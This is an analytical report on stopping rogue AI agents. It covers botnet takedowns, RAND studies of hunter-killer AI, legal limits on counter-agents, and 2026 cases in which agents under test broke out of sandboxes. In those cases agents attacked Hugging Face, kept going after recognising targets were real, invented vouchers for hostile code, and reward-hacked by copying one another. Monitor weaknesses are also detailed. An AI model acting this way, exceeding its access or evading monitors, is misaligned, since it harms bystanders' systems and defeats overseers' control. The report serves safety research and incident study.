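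The operations described here all targeted ordinary hostile programs. Police still concentrate on central services where they can. In March 2026, authorities in France, the United States and the Netherlands acted against Bitsidy, a payment service, and socksescort.com, a criminal service that hid where its customers' internet traffic came from. According to Parquet de Paris (2026), the French investigation began with an American tip that some of the servers were in France.

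### When there is no server to take over

PlugX was unusually easy to remove. All its copies contacted one fixed address and ran commands from whoever controlled it, because they had no cryptographic way to check who had sent the commands. PlugX also had a built-in command to delete itself. Hajime, by contrast, had no command server, and its copies accepted only instructions signed by its author.

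Even with PlugX, removal commands could not reach computers on isolated networks. Operators may also resist removal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* describes an operation against a network of more than 200,000 consumer devices, during which the hackers tried unsuccessfully to stop the FBI.

For a rogue agent that relies on a hosted model, the provider's servers work much like a command server, but an agent that runs its own copy of the weights need not contact any outside server. It may also have entered each machine in a different way, such as with a stolen password on one and through a software flaw on another, so there would be no common backdoor, like the Exchange web shells, that the police could use to list the infected machines. A judge could still authorise the police to act on the four hundred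 machines, but they would first have to find them and then find a way into each one.

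## AI agents that left their test environments, and how they were stopped

The police operations removed ordinary hostile programs. In July and August 2026, several AI developers and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents under test had acted on other people's systems without permission. The tests measured how well the agents could hack, so the testers had turned off some of the public versions' safeguards. These were probably the easiest rogue agents anyone will have to stop, because each had a known operator who could end the test.

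### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The largest case began with a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on those tasks bypassed the restrictions, left messages for one another on an improvised board and looked for ways to cheat. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

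Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials, private code and some data. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did; according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring flagged it. Its staff then closed the flaws, removed the intruder's access, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. They did this without knowing who was running the agents or which model the agents used.

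Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with AI models hosted by other companies, but those companies' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model on its own machines. A counter-agent built on a hosted model could face the same refusals during an emergency.

OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with having "detected and stopped" the activity on its systems, which may overstate Hugging Face's role. METR found that the attack had already slowed by the morning of 12 July, partly because many of the agents' test runs had ended. The evidence that Hugging Face cleaned up its own machines is stronger than the evidence that it stopped the attack.

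OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened, despite earlier warnings, Fortune (2026) reported. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to similar activity, but those on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. In early July, the agents overloaded a shared service until it failed. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

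The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's own network, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, and in the meantime agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face. The two investigations turned out to concern the same incident.

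Stopping the last of the models took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that everything using that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version. As with Reaper, it was hard to tell when the job was finished, even though OpenAI owned the computers and knew exactly which models it was looking for.

The agents had also used an account on each of four other online services. Two of those accounts served as a relay or as storage. OpenAI preserved the publicly accessible files in one of them as evidence, then removed the files, and said it was notifying the services' owners directly.

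OpenAI disclosed a smaller case the day before it announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), an unreleased model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and OpenAI paused the model.

### One faulty test environment and three developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April.

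All six involved a test environment from Irregular, an outside testing company. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the environment was connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told Claude that it was not. Claude therefore assumed, at least at first, that the real systems it found were part of the exercise. In four runs against the same company, the model eventually recognised that its target was real but carried on. In another run, a newer model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

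Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. It tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July and had reached two of them by 30 July. Neither had noticed the intrusion. Without the review, the organisations might never have known there was anything to clean up.

One of the three cases affected machines that the agent had not selected. The agent published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems downloaded and ran the package before the library's security system removed it about an hour later. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems.

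Removing the package from the library prevented new downloads but did not help the fifteen systems that had already run it. Anthropic notified the library's operators and tried to contact the security company, but it did not report contacting the owners of the other fourteen systems. Of all the systems in these incidents, those fourteen are the most like the four hundred machines in the earlier example, because they belonged to strangers who had probably noticed nothing. However, they had run an ordinary hostile program, not the agent, which was running in a test environment.

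Irregular's tests led to two more disclosures. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website whose address happened to match a fictional target's. Irregular paused the tests and began repairs, and the affected parties were notified. The next day, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had compromised an outside organisation, according to a letter to its chief executive from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026). The News quoted an Irregular spokesperson as calling this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

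By then, Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, had counted at least four such disclosures in a month. The incidents were less independent than that count suggests, because a fault at one supplier led to cases at three developers.

### The AI Security Institute's study

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran seven models a total of 122 times while comparing two simulated networks that it uses to test hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

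AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI cautions that most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

These rates don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had turned off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had not told them to avoid using that access against outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. This was a failure to limit what the agents could do with the access AISI had given them, not a breakout from their sandbox.

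In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert hostile code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

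By then the agents had left accounts and other material on GitHub, and one had published instructions for reusing them. Later agents found this material and reused it. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub credential that another developer's agent had left publicly visible. GitHub worked with AISI to remove the material and notify the users the agents had dealt with.

### Ending the test and cleaning up

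In all of these cases, the agents were running in test environments, so their operators could stop them by ending the tests, without sending a program after them onto other people's machines. At Hugging Face, the agents had installed ordinary software that carried out their commands, while the agents themselves kept running at OpenAI. A counter-agent that searched Hugging Face's servers for a running AI model would not have found one.

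Noticing the agents took much longer than stopping them:

| Tests | From first known outside action to discovery | From discovery to stopping the tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July tests | 11 days | about 5.5 hours |
| Anthropic's tests | about 3 months, for the earliest case | the same day |
| AISI's tests | up to 3 days | within an hour |

The alert of 19 July counts as OpenAI's discovery because staff who saw earlier signs had not recognised how serious they were. Anthropic's affected runs had probably finished long before anyone looked, so stopping its tests prevented new incidents but did not shorten earlier ones. Earlier detection could have saved days or months in these cases, compared with the hours that a faster way to remove agents would have saved.

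A counter-agent might have looked most attractive to Hugging Face in the week before it learned that the agents were OpenAI's, when it knew that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it and might be attacking others. But the agents had worked through other people's accounts and rented computing, so a program sent back along their route would have entered bystanders' systems. OpenAI had also begun stopping the agents before either company knew that they were investigating the same incident.

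Ending a test doesn't remove what its agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in a shared service and used it to regain administrator access. This didn't require the earlier agents to be running, and a counter-agent that searched only for active agents would have left the material in place.

Cleaning up properly meant replacing credentials, deleting accounts, rebuilding machines and taking down files. A visiting program usually lacks the authority for this work, which belongs to the owner of the machine or account. Some of the damage was also irreversible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Deleting that dataset would not remove any copies people had already downloaded.

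### Shutdown systems

OpenAI responded by trying to detect and stop such agents sooner. It expanded the use of software that monitors an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. The most serious alerts now reach staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

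On 27 June, on-call staff linked the alert to a real test and saw no need to stop the test. Under the new rule, a serious alert of that kind would lead to a pause unless staff could show that nothing was wrong.

OpenAI is also developing tools to halt tests company-wide by task or type of agent, and a system that ends a test if nobody responds to an alert. It says it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". For now, a person decides whether to stop a test in most cases.

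OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The result is promising, but OpenAI had already studied this attack in detail, and the next one may look different.

Anthropic published less flattering results for its own monitoring in its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that, over ten trials, the monitoring caught only eight of forty simulated attacks every time. It never caught half of the forty, so an automatic shutdown that relied on it would not have stopped those attacks. METR also spent three weeks attacking the system and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, some of which have since been fixed.

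Businesses that use agents can buy similar controls. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, developed Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, an agent or a company's entire account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs to work. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of credentials the customer controls, but the product presumably can't block credentials an agent has stolen from someone else.

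All these systems act on an operator's own agents, computers or accounts, which makes automatic shutdown much easier to justify. If OpenAI's monitor raises a false alarm, OpenAI loses some time on a test, and it can decide for itself how many false alarms to accept in return for a faster response. If the same alarm released a counter-agent onto the internet, other people would suffer the consequences of the mistake. Weaver and Ellis had the same worry about detectors that would release a counter-worm automatically.

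In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence would cut off the computing power of an agent outside its developer's control, even if the agent had its own copy of the model, without sending a program after it. According to Axios, versions of this technology exist but would need strengthening against deliberate evasion, and countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all such chips had it. Chips already in use without the feature would presumably keep working.

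### Whether any agent has kept itself running

None of the agents in these incidents is known to have kept itself running where its developer could not stop it. Anthropic reported that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself", or copy itself out of the company's control, in any of its three cases. OpenAI's account of what its agents took from outside systems lists credentials, code and data, but no model weights. Sourbut still described a full escape as hypothetical in October 2026.

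These incidents are weak evidence about whether agents could copy themselves, because nobody was testing for that. The agents were trying to pass hacking tests, and moving to another machine would not have improved their scores. They did show some of the abilities an escape would require, by gaining control of other people's servers, running their own software there and leaving material that later agents could use. But they did not show that they could obtain their own weights and run them on someone else's hardware.

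Other cases may be unpublished. Anthropic found its incidents only because it searched its records, and the two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Criminals who lost control of an agent running on a public model would have little reason to report it.

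## Expert studies and crisis exercises on using AI to remove a rogue AI

Nobody appears to have sent a program after an escaped AI agent yet, but a few experts have considered what would happen if a government tried. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American think tank RAND, examines two kinds of AI that might be used for this.

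Vermeer assumed a much worse emergency than four hundred infected machines. In his scenario, a rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, and it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and the survival of the US government. He considered only measures the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. This excluded local steps, such as cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. He told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work. In his paper he tests such ideas and doesn't recommend building anything.

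The other two options he examined seem more drastic than almost any program: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated in space, which would damage electronics on the ground, and a global internet shutdown. He roughly estimated that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 detonations, and other nuclear powers might retaliate. A shutdown would probably be incomplete and would leave the AI in place.

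### Digital vermin

The first kind of program, which Vermeer credits to his colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin". These programs would copy themselves onto machines and use computing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would also modify themselves to suit each new environment. Unlike Reaper, they wouldn't remove anything. Their supposed advantage is that they could hinder the rogue AI wherever it spread, and in principle they wouldn't have to recognise it.

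Vermeer doubts that these counter-agents could compete with a powerful rogue AI, which might adapt faster and wipe them out. The rogue AI might also have secured the machines it controlled against other intruders, as Weaver and Ellis expected a worm's author to do.

Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a kill switch but treats it as optional, for two reasons. In a catastrophe, stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards, and the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it against the vermin. The second reason applies to any stop signal that an opponent could forge or trigger. But without a kill switch, the senders would have to find programs that had been changing themselves since their release, on machines all over the world.

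The harm to bystanders would also be deliberate, because digital vermin would work by slowing people's computers, which Welchia did only by accident. Vermeer compares their release to introducing an invasive pest into an ecosystem. That harm might be justified to prevent a global catastrophe, but it would make no sense for the four hundred machines, whose owners could get the same result by switching them off.

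### A hunter-killer AI

The second kind, a "hunter-killer" AI, is much closer to Reaper. It would spread to the machines the rogue AI had reached, find it and remove it. Vermeer says it must be able to get into those machines and defeat an adaptable opponent, and it must stay under human control or share human aims.

Vermeer isn't sure the last two are compatible. A hunter that had to wait for approval or keep within strict limits might lose to a rogue AI that did neither. Giving the hunter the same independence as its target might let it win, but its senders would then have released a second AI they could not reliably stop. Vermeer suggests that other AI systems could act as guardrails, though he thinks these might slow the hunter too much.

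The hunter might have a large advantage in computing power. A rogue AI would have to run on whatever devices it could hijack, while a government could give its hunter whole data centres. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the limits on the hunter, if an AI's ability depends on its computing power. The advantage would shrink if the hunter copied itself onto strangers' machines and each copy had to run on whatever computing power it found there.

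Vermeer warns that either kind of program could have unintended consequences, escape its senders' control or contain weaknesses the rogue AI could exploit. He still judges these programs more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. He concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should concentrate on preventing such a crisis and on agreeing plans with one another beforehand.

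These are one researcher's judgements, and he calls them preliminary. He did not run a simulation or build a prototype. He also didn't consider the rogue AI's head start, though a head start largely decided the outcome in Weaver and Ellis's simulations of equally fast worms. He didn't discuss whether the machines' owners would have to consent, perhaps because few people would insist on consent in the emergency he describes.

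### First resort or last

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, would consider such a program much earlier in a crisis. His framework ranks responses to an AI that deliberately resists human control in three classes. The lowest includes closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and "countermeasure AI deployment". The next includes shutting down networks, and the highest includes shutting down power supplies. Ranking such a program as less drastic than a blackout makes sense only if it works as intended, since any faults would spread with it.

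Gruetzemacher also separates containing an AI from eliminating it, and puts containment first. If the authorities lifted the restrictions before eliminating the AI, they would face the same problem again. He warns that a contained AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, or use deception to avoid removal. Vermeer suggests the opposite order in one example, with the AI tool deployed first and an internet shutdown afterward.

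For a counter-agent that spreads, it matters whether the authorities release it before or after they cut the connections between networks. If they release it after, neither it nor its target can cross between networks, and someone would have to put the counter-agent into each network separately. If they release it before, it can travel freely, but so can its target.

The two researchers' views aren't fully independent, because Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper. He writes that preparing measures of this kind would require national-security-level authorisation, even though some are in his lowest class.

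### What officials asked for in an exercise

RAND also ran a crisis exercise about a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes four runs of a two-hour scenario called Robot Insurgency, beginning in spring 2025. By its count, 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere took part. One group consisted entirely of current or former officials, while another had nine junior analysts among its twelve members.

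The players acted as the senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the President. In the first turn, they learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country. Other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody told the players who was responsible.

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, so a wrong guess could have been disastrous. They thought some steps were worth taking in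 any case, including protecting critical infrastructure and isolating possibly compromised data centres.

The second turn was set a week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown. All four groups now wanted to attack the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

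Smith and colleagues don't mention anyone proposing a program that would pursue the agents from machine to machine. The closest request came from players who wanted to develop AI for cyber defence during a crisis. The lack of such a proposal is weak evidence that the players would have rejected a counter-agent, since they had two hours, no preparation and a long list of other problems. But it shows that experienced officials did not immediately think of one.

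The report doesn't say who would have authorised a counter-agent, but the players were advising the President, who would presumably have had to approve any counterattack. They also wanted rules of engagement for such a threat, which suggests they thought the existing ones didn't cover it.

In two of the runs, players discussed what the public might do on its own. Some thought civilians might have to help, perhaps by destroying potentially dangerous machines. Others objected that vigilantes could destroy systems the country needed and make the crisis worse. BrickerBot's author had already done something similar to other people's routers and cameras.

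A counter-agent could also give other governments the attribution problem the players had. Chinese officials who found an American program moving through Chinese networks would need to know quickly whether it was sent to remove a rogue AI or to attack them. Players in all four groups wanted a back channel to China for a crisis like this, and a government would need one before it released a program that might cross borders.

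### When an incident becomes an emergency

A government that had such a program would still need to know when to use it. In another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks also differ in how they escalate a risk. Somani and colleagues want developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, but warn that these may fail if an AI has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

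Some governments have begun to plan for AI emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. According to The Future Society's *AI Security Policy*, California, New York and the European Union require reports of AI incidents, but the United States has no federal plan for responding when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. Without agreed thresholds, the people who built a counter-agent might decide for themselves when the situation was bad enough to release it.

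### Military agents that stay among friendly machines

Armed forces have thought for longer about programs that fight other programs, and one NATO research group published a policy on whether such programs may spread. The group's report, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018), is about agents that would defend the computers on a military vehicle, ship or drone from hostile software.

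A person or an authorised process would install each agent on a computer, where the agent would normally stay. It could move or copy itself only between friendly computers, and only under "exceptional and well-specified conditions" of military necessity. It could delete or quarantine software only on the computer where it was running, and rules of engagement would govern when it did so.

Kott and colleagues knew that earlier proposals for "good viruses" had drawn strong criticism. They reply that their agent isn't a virus, because it spreads only under explicit conditions among authorised and cooperating machines. It could still be a worm in Spafford's sense, so their better argument is that having permission to spread removes much of the objection. The armed forces would own the machines, choose the conditions and suffer most of the damage from the agent's mistakes.

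They admit that the agent might disable a friendly computer or destroy important data, and they argue that commanders would have to weigh this risk against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. A company would be unlikely to accept that reasoning if a counter-agent had crashed its accounts server.

The group wanted human controllers to be able to observe and redirect the agents. But the agents need independence because an enemy may jam communications, which could also block a controller's order to stop. This is a strong reason to keep such an agent on one machine most of the time.

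The policy describes technology that did not yet exist. *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (Théron and Kott, 2019) reported that the group did not expect the technology to be ready for daily military use for 10 to 15 years, or until 2029 at the earliest.

### A programme for other people's networks

DARPA, the US Defense Department agency that funded Creeper when it was called ARPA, has also paid for research on agents that would enter machines without their owners' consent. Its *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems* (2017) invited proposals for agents that could enter third-party networks, find botnet software and neutralise it. The agents had to work even if the owners were unaware of the infection and took no part. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA hires two trusted computing companies to devise cyber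 security* (2018), DARPA awarded two companies contracts, one of which was worth $6.5 million.

In slides about the programme, DARPA called operations against individual infected machines "feasible in principle but unreliable and unsafe", citing precedents including Welchia and Hajime. It also called such operations risky and illegal for private companies. DARPA hoped that better engineering would solve the safety problem.

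Under the call, some kinds of network or device could be off limits. The developers had to explain how they would confine an agent's movements and how it would shut down cleanly, either when its work was done or when it found no botnet. By the last phase, they were to have used formal verification to prove mathematically that the software follows its rules of operation, tested agents on 10,000 simulated networks, and demonstrated the system in a military exercise.

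These agents would have had less freedom than a worm, because their operators would choose which infected network to put them in. Once inside, an agent would find its own way from machine to machine. This limits how far a mistake can spread, but it does not ensure that the machines' owners have consented.

Choosing the right network would also have been difficult. DARPA wanted 95 per cent accuracy by the final phase. Suppose this meant correctly classifying 95 per cent of infected networks and 95 per cent of clean ones, and that ten in every thousand networks were infected. For every thousand networks, the system would correctly flag nine or ten and wrongly flag about fifty, so roughly five out of six agents would enter a network with nothing to remove. The rule about ending cleanly would limit the harm, but the agent would already have broken in. Formal verification would not prevent these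 errors, because an agent can follow its rules perfectly in the wrong network.

DARPA required the agents to operate under "appropriate privacy and other legal authorities" but didn't specify which authority would allow them into a stranger's network. The programme's web page, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems*, marks the work as complete but gives no results. The programme shows that a government took the idea seriously enough to fund it, but not whether the agents were ever safe to use. It also targeted ordinary botnets, which don't devise new tactics as a rogue AI might.

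### When agents copy one another's shortcuts

All these proposals allow many agents to work at once. If the counter-agents were AI agents and could see one another's work, they might copy bad behavior from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found this among AI agents writing software. He ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test, which it could pass only by cheating in a way its instructions forbade.

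When agents built on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who saw them in the record still went on to cheat.

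Vaid did not test counter-agents. All his tasks were programming problems, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A simple removal script would not learn from its neighbours, but a group of AI counter-agents might well keep a shared record of the machines they had cleared. If one reported a machine as clean without searching it, or entered a network that was off limits, and the system accepted the result, others might do the same. The fault would then spread through the group even if none of the agents could copy itself.

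The choice of model seems to matter. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. This result may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites an earlier study in which a previous Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Warnings from honest agents also helped, particularly if nobody had yet approved the cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, most agents cheated despite a warning. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68 per cent still copied the cheat, down from 96 per cent. Correcting the record might therefore not be enough, and a sender who found that one counter-agent had broken the rules might have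 to stop the whole group.

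## Should the same rules bind the counter-agent and its target?

A sender who may have to stop a whole group of counter-agents is in much the same position as a developer whose own agents have gone rogue. The owner of a machine may also see little difference between a counter-agent and its target, since both arrive without permission and can delete files. This similarity is the basis of the simplest moral argument against a counter-agent that spreads.

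### The argument from equal treatment

The argument has three premises. First, it is wrong for a rogue agent to run on a machine without permission from someone entitled to give it. Second, a counter-agent that travels through strangers' machines also runs there without permission. Third, the rogue agent's presence is wrong because it lacks permission, whatever the agent is for. If all three are true, it is wrong to send the counter-agent, and any rule against one program also applies to the other.

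Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise. The second is true of the program meant for the four hundred machines, but not of every counter-agent. The argument doesn't apply to Reaper, which probably ran on computers whose operators had agreed to accept visiting programs, or to a remover that a company sends through its own network.

The real dispute is about the third premise. Even a program that does no damage can burden a computer's owner just by being there, which is a problem for anyone who argues that a rogue agent is wrong only because of the damage it does, and that a harmless remover would therefore be fine. In *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, Bontchev, who studied viruses at the University of Hamburg, describes a lawyer with poor sight whose computer caught a fairly harmless virus. The lawyer relied on software that displayed his documents in large type, and its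 maker refused to support it until he had removed the virus and reinstalled the software. Bontchev also noted that a false alarm does as much harm as a real infection, because people waste the same time looking for the cause. An owner who found a counter-agent would have to investigate it as an intruder, as owners did with Welchia.

### Good intentions

One problem with exempting a counter-agent because it is meant to help is that the same reason would excuse too many other agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how a test was scored, which is hardly malicious, and an agent that broke into a server to install a missing patch would have an even better excuse. The sender may also be wrong about what helps. One computer user, in a complaint collected by Bontchev, objected that whoever writes such a program claims to "know better than me what software I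 should run on my machine".

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US federal law against entering computers without authorisation, gives good intentions little weight. Robert Tappan Morris, the Cornell graduate student who wrote the 1988 worm, said he had not meant it to do damage, and a friend said he had only wanted to see whether it could be done. He became the first person convicted of a felony under the Act. In 1991 an appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove that he meant to enter the computers without authorisation, but not that he meant to harm them. He received a fairly mild sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000.

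Congress has since rewritten that part of the Act, but in 2006 Weaver and Ellis still concluded that anyone whose counter-worm infected other people's machines would have committed a felony. A good purpose may be a reason to punish the sender less, but it doesn't make the entry permitted.

Morris's worm also did most of its damage because of a precaution. He expected some administrators to protect their machines by making them falsely report that they already had the worm, so he had it copy itself anyway about one time in seven. Machines filled up with copies until they were too slow to use. The sender of a counter-agent would face a similar choice, because a rogue agent could make a machine report that it was already clean. If the counter-agent skipped machines that reported this, it would miss its target, and if it ignored the reports, it might keep returning to clean machines.

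### A sender who can pay

Another reply is that the counter-agent has a known sender, whom owners can sue and governments can fine. This is an advantage over Welchia and BrickerBot, whose creators were anonymous, so nobody could claim compensation from them.

But OpenAI and Anthropic are also known and able to pay, and nobody concluded that this entitled their agents to enter other people's systems. Leaving a neighbour the price of a day's hire doesn't make it acceptable to take their car without asking. Liability gives the sender a reason to be careful and the system's owner some money if that care fails, but the owner still has no say in whether to take the risk.

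Compensation also works only if the money is enough and the owner knows whom to ask for it. The appeals court in Morris's case put the cost of dealing with his worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per installation. If each of the four hundred machines cost as much as one of those installations, the total would be between $80,000 and about $21 million. An owner whose computer crashed might never connect the crash with a program that had since deleted itself.

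### Emergencies

Few people would call it trespass if someone saw smoke coming from a neighbour's house and broke a window to get in. Similarly, if a rogue agent were about to switch off a hospital's ventilators, the hospital would be unlikely to object to someone removing the agent without permission.

That excuse depends on the facts at one house at one moment, namely that there is a fire, nobody is there to ask, and breaking in will probably help. A program that spreads enters many machines, and the facts may be different on each. By the two-hundredth machine, the rogue agent may be dormant, or the owner may be at the keyboard. Welchia was still getting into new networks five weeks after its release.

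Somebody also has to decide whether there is an emergency. If the program's own assessment were enough, a rogue agent that had misread its situation would have the same excuse. Emergency laws therefore tend to still require approval but let it come later. The German bill, for instance, gives the police three days to get a court's confirmation. By then a counter-agent that copied itself could have spread to all four hundred machines, and the court would be reviewing a spread that was already complete.

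An emergency can justify a counter-agent entering a particular system, and a catastrophe as bad as the one Vermeer imagined for RAND might justify entering a great many. But emergencies are a poor basis for a general rule that counter-agents may spread, since most rogue agents so far have caused nothing like that catastrophe.

### What a warrant can cover

The appeal to lawful authority is a better reply because it holds both programs to the same rule. No program may run on a machine without permission from someone entitled to give it. A court is entitled to give that permission, so a police remover with a warrant satisfies the rule that the rogue agent breaks. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by a law enforcement agency, as the law firm Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’*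 (2026) explains.

However, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a warrant to describe specifically the place officers will search and the things they will seize. That is hard to do for a program that picks its own next machine, because when the judge signs the warrant, nobody knows which machines the program will pick.

The PlugX warrants identified machines by a rule instead of a list, but the FBI knew each machine was infected before acting on it, because the machine had contacted the server. A counter-agent would usually have to enter a machine to find out whether the rogue agent was there, so the search would come before the evidence that justified it.

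Suppose the four hundred machines are scattered among ten thousand that the counter-agent could enter, and it can't tell from outside which ones they are. To find all four hundred, it would also have to search the 9,600 that aren't running the agent. A warrant for "every machine running the agent" wouldn't cover those searches. A warrant for all ten thousand would come close to permission to search anywhere, which the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent.

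A police officer with a warrant who finds two flats at the address instead of one can stop and telephone the judge, but a program that reached a newspaper's server or a doctor's records would have to apply whatever rule it was released with. Court authority therefore answers the argument from equal treatment for removals like those the FBI has carried out, where somebody identifies each machine before acting on it or the machine makes contact itself. Court authority answers the argument for a program that searches as it spreads only if a judge is willing to approve searches of machines that nobody suspects.

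### Private companies with a government licence

The security team in the example is not the police. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, notes that if a company broke into an attacker's systems, its employees could go to federal prison. People have proposed changing the law since at least 2013, usually under the name "hacking back".

Earlier proposals to allow it stalled in Congress, as Alexander Rudolph wrote when Representative David Schweikert introduced a new bill in August 2025. Schweikert's bill would let the President authorise companies to pursue cybercriminals abroad by giving them letters of marque, the licences that once allowed private ships to attack an enemy's shipping. In 2026, Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* reported that Congress had not acted on it.

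The idea came back in July 2026, when a Senate committee approved a pilot scheme for private hacking (Waterman, 2026, *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism*). A week later, a new letters-of-marque bill reached the House, with a Senate version from Mike Lee (Office of Congressman Tim Burchett, 2026, *Congressman Burchett Introduces Bill to Allow to President to Issue Cyber Letters*).

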